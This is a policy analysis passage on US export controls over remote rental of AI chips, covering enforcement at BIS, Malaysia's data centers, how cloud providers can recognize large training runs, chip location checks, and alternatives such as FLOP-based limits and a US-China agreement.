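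Licensing rented chips has practically no effect on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's owner can do more to prevent it, by banning suspicious accounts and refusing to answer dangerous questions.

Further training of an open-weight model is just as hard to stop. A tenth of the threshold cluster could train a DeepSeek-V3-sized model on another 100 billion tokens in about nine days, and a developer could find that many chips in China or almost any other country. Someone who wanted a model for hacking or weapons work would probably start this way, since it is much cheaper than training a new model.

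### Who would notice an unlicensed rental

BIS has few people to look for violations. In fiscal year 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees, who handled export controls on everything from chips to machine tools. Only about a dozen of its export control officers worked abroad.

The Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed took far longer than a training run. The department opened the inquiry in 2024 and did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist until 24 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Even if the inquiry began at the very end of 2024, a company could have finished seven 90-day training runs before the listing.

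More staff might not have made the Commerce Department much faster to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the department had acted late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to The Korea Times. License decisions will be open to the same kind of pressure.

Cooperation with host countries has also been uneven. Singapore's authorities said they "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans during their 2025 investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. But the US departments emphasize that their agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police that June. Both accounts could be true, since the two countries could inspect a site together without sharing much intelligence.

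Malaysia did not require data centers to reveal who used their machines, although people in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. When the US rule took effect, the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Royce Tan, an analyst, who says most operators had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling for a tenant's own servers, and may not know who is using the chips.

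The Malaysian government plans to make operators disclose their electricity use and how many controlled chips they import. It expects to bring a data center bill to Parliament in 2027, possibly after the 17 February US deadline for licensing existing rentals. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the trade minister has asked the US for shipping documents before he accuses anyone of illegal re-exports.

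Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, investing about 60 billion ringgit to China's roughly 38 billion. The second finance minister said "We will comply" in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, and the government has told data centers not to serve the blacklisted companies. The economic cost seems bearable. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that even a six-month disruption to data centers, with a quarter of construction postponed, would reduce 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points.

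BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including a lower status in the US export control system. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not published its evidence against each of the five countries or explained how it will measure success. A government trying to satisfy BIS would have trouble knowing when it had done enough.

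BIS also relies on chip sellers to question their customers. *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, reports that Huang could not tell lawmakers what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company. A chief executive need not know the details of every customer, but someone senior should remember why Nvidia stopped selling to one that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its equipment.

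### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows how many machines a tenant leases, for how long, how much power they use and how much data they exchange. This information is often enough to recognize a large training run, even if the tenant keeps its software and data private.

| What the provider can measure | Large training run | Answering users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | Close to the maximum for weeks, with short dips on all machines at once | Rises and falls with the number of users |
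| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular | Lighter, mostly within small groups of machines |
| Traffic with the outside | Uploads of data and downloads of weights, with little in between | A steady stream of questions and answers |
| Duration | One job on most of the machines for weeks or months | Many short jobs, with no natural end |

Power use dips during training because all the chips calculate at the same time, then use less power while they exchange results before the next step. In 2025, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings as a threat to the stability of electricity grids, and proposed ways to smooth them. If data centers adopt such measures, power use will become a less reliable sign of training.

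Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because the model spends most of the run generating attempts, much as it generates responses for ordinary users. Large scientific simulations can also look like training, since they can keep many machines busy and communicating constantly for weeks. A provider would do better to combine several measurements than to rely on one, and it might ask the tenant for an explanation.

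An outsider who sees only the electricity bill would find a threshold cluster much harder to identify. At full load, a threshold cluster of H100s uses about 1 megawatt before cooling, but five GB200 racks with slightly more TPP use only about 0.6 megawatts. Either would be less than a thousandth of Malaysia's data center capacity. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) quotes Tom's Hardware as saying it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone. Power records could still expose a site that had imported thousands of chips but used hardly any electricity.

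None of these measurements shows whether a model is dangerous. Two tenants could train models on virus genomes, one to design vaccines and the other to design a weapon, using the same number of chips for the same time and much of the same data. The provider would see two nearly identical jobs. Even the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what it can do until testing it.

Reading the tenant's data and code would help in obvious cases, such as a dataset on nerve agents. But companies treat their data and code as trade secrets, and few would let a foreign data center inspect them. Testing the finished model would be more informative. BIS could require this test as a condition of licensing the largest runs, although a developer could still retrain the model afterward.

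### Chips that report their location

A chip can help prove where it is by replying to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply 5 milliseconds after sending a signal, the signal and reply can have traveled at most 1,000 kilometers in total, so the chip is within 500 kilometers. That range includes Kuala Lumpur but no part of mainland China. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that a different chip can't reply in its place.

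In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. US senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to prevent diversion, The Korea Times reports. The Chinese government is suspicious of such tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking features and "back doors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

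Location checks could make smuggling much harder if buyers have to use them and the keys stay secret. They would not reveal a rental, because a chip in Jakarta rented to a company in Shanghai would correctly report that it is in Jakarta. Controlling remote access depends on the customer's identity, which the chip cannot verify.

### Buying time or giving up leverage

Supporters say the rule protects the American lead in AI. Fedasiuk calls it "a significant step in the right direction", but adds that everything will depend on enforcement. The strongest evidence for his view is that Chinese developers rent a large share of the chips suitable for training leading models. Investors with money at stake also expected the rule to hurt Chinese developers. Shares in two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, fell by more than 6 percent at one point on 17 November, according to The Business Times, though one day's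 trading is weak evidence.

Some of Fedasiuk's other evidence is weaker. He says the White House stated that Moonshot used servers in Thailand to train Kimi K3, but Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used them to train its models. He also cites Singapore's nearly 20 percent share of Nvidia's revenue as a sign of how much computing power Chinese companies rent in the region, but many companies pay for chips through Singapore and have them delivered elsewhere.

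ChinaTalk suggested in November that remote access made about six months' difference to the AI lead. The UK institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind could handle tasks less than half as long. A delay of that length could matter to a hospital that used the time to fix its systems, but if nobody prepared, the same attacks would happen later.

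Critics say the rule helps Chinese chipmakers. Huang argued in his prepared remarks that restricting American suppliers could help Huawei and others develop competing technology and expand Chinese influence abroad (Ozimek, 2026, *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony*). Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but others make it too. The economist Haishi Li told Pak that export controls slow Chinese AI companies while giving Chinese chipmakers "the whole Chinese market". Shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent on the day the AI developers' shares fell.

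Supporters can reply that Chinese chipmakers were already short of supply, so more customers won't immediately lead to more chips. The Chinese government also wants domestic chips whatever Washington does, as China's own restrictions on the H200 show. This is a good answer for the next year or two, but over a longer period, higher prices and guaranteed customers would help pay for new factories, and Chinese chipmakers would no longer have to compete with rented Nvidia chips.

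Critics also object that renting gives the United States some visibility and leverage. A foreign operator can shut off a Chinese tenant, and the US government can threaten to cut off that operator's supply of chips. Both kinds of pressure disappear if the tenant moves its training to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. The critics are right about the potential leverage but exaggerate the visibility, since even Malaysia's government did not know who was using the country's data centers. A license requirement could increase both visibility and leverage if BIS approved harmless projects and demanded information in return. If BIS refused nearly everyone, Chinese companies would be more likely to move their training to Huawei chips.

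The effect on American companies is mixed. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* warns that limits on remote access would probably also slow AI development in the United States. But the rule exempts American companies, which should help US cloud providers in Malaysia. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand there to shift toward companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. One of them also thinks cloud providers may buy from more chip suppliers, which would hurt Nvidia.

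The rule has also caused friction with China, whose commerce ministry said it went against an understanding between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China could restrict exports of critical minerals. Its suspension of a ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. All three have uses in electronics or weapons, so retaliation could harm the industries the controls are supposed to protect.

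### Alternatives to licensing by nationality

The mildest alternative is to make providers identify their customers without banning any of them. The US proposal of January 2024 would have done this for American providers. A version that also covered foreign data centers could show the government who rents large clusters and give police leads after an attack. Fedasiuk thinks basic checks would cost operators little. Tan suggests a confidential reporting system, so operators wouldn't have to expose their clients' business secrets. Identification by itself would not stop a dangerous run, and front companies would remain a problem. But it could cover criminals from any country, whom the November rule mostly doesn't cover.

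A second option is to regulate large training runs, whoever carries them out. This would take into account how long a rental lasts, which the 12 million TPP threshold does not. At 40 percent utilization, four GB200 racks could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in five years, roughly twice as much as GPT-4's training took, without needing a license under the new control. Five racks would need a license even for a week, in which they could perform only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, some 200 times less.

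A limit in FLOP would treat these two leases more sensibly and could be set lower for risky subjects. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but set the limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23. Evo 2, a large DNA model, would be well above the lower limit. A FLOP limit would still miss most adaptation of existing models, and it would have to be revised regularly as training became more efficient. Providers would also have to find out what training a tenant had already done elsewhere.

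Safeguards on models, such as refusals and limits on who may use a model, address the danger more directly than chip controls do, and would have been more relevant to the GTG-1002 hackers. But they don't work against a developer that wants to build a weapon, and they work poorly once the weights are public. For open-weight models, the most important decision is therefore whether to release the weights.

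An agreement with China could cover Chinese-made chips and Chinese developers, which American licensing can't. There is some basis for one. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In its account of their November meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but did not mention chips. The two governments could start with goals they seem to share, such as keeping models that help with biological weapons away from terrorists. They could share test results or agree not to publish the weights of models that fail certain tests.

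Verifying a limit on training would be much harder. An inspector in a Chinese data center would face the same problem as a cloud provider in Malaysia: power use and network traffic can show that a training run is large, but not whether it is dangerous. Each government would also worry that the other's inspectors were spying. An agreement about testing and publishing models would require less access to data centers, because anyone can test a model once its weights are public. It would be too late to withdraw the model by then, but others could see that the agreement had been violated.
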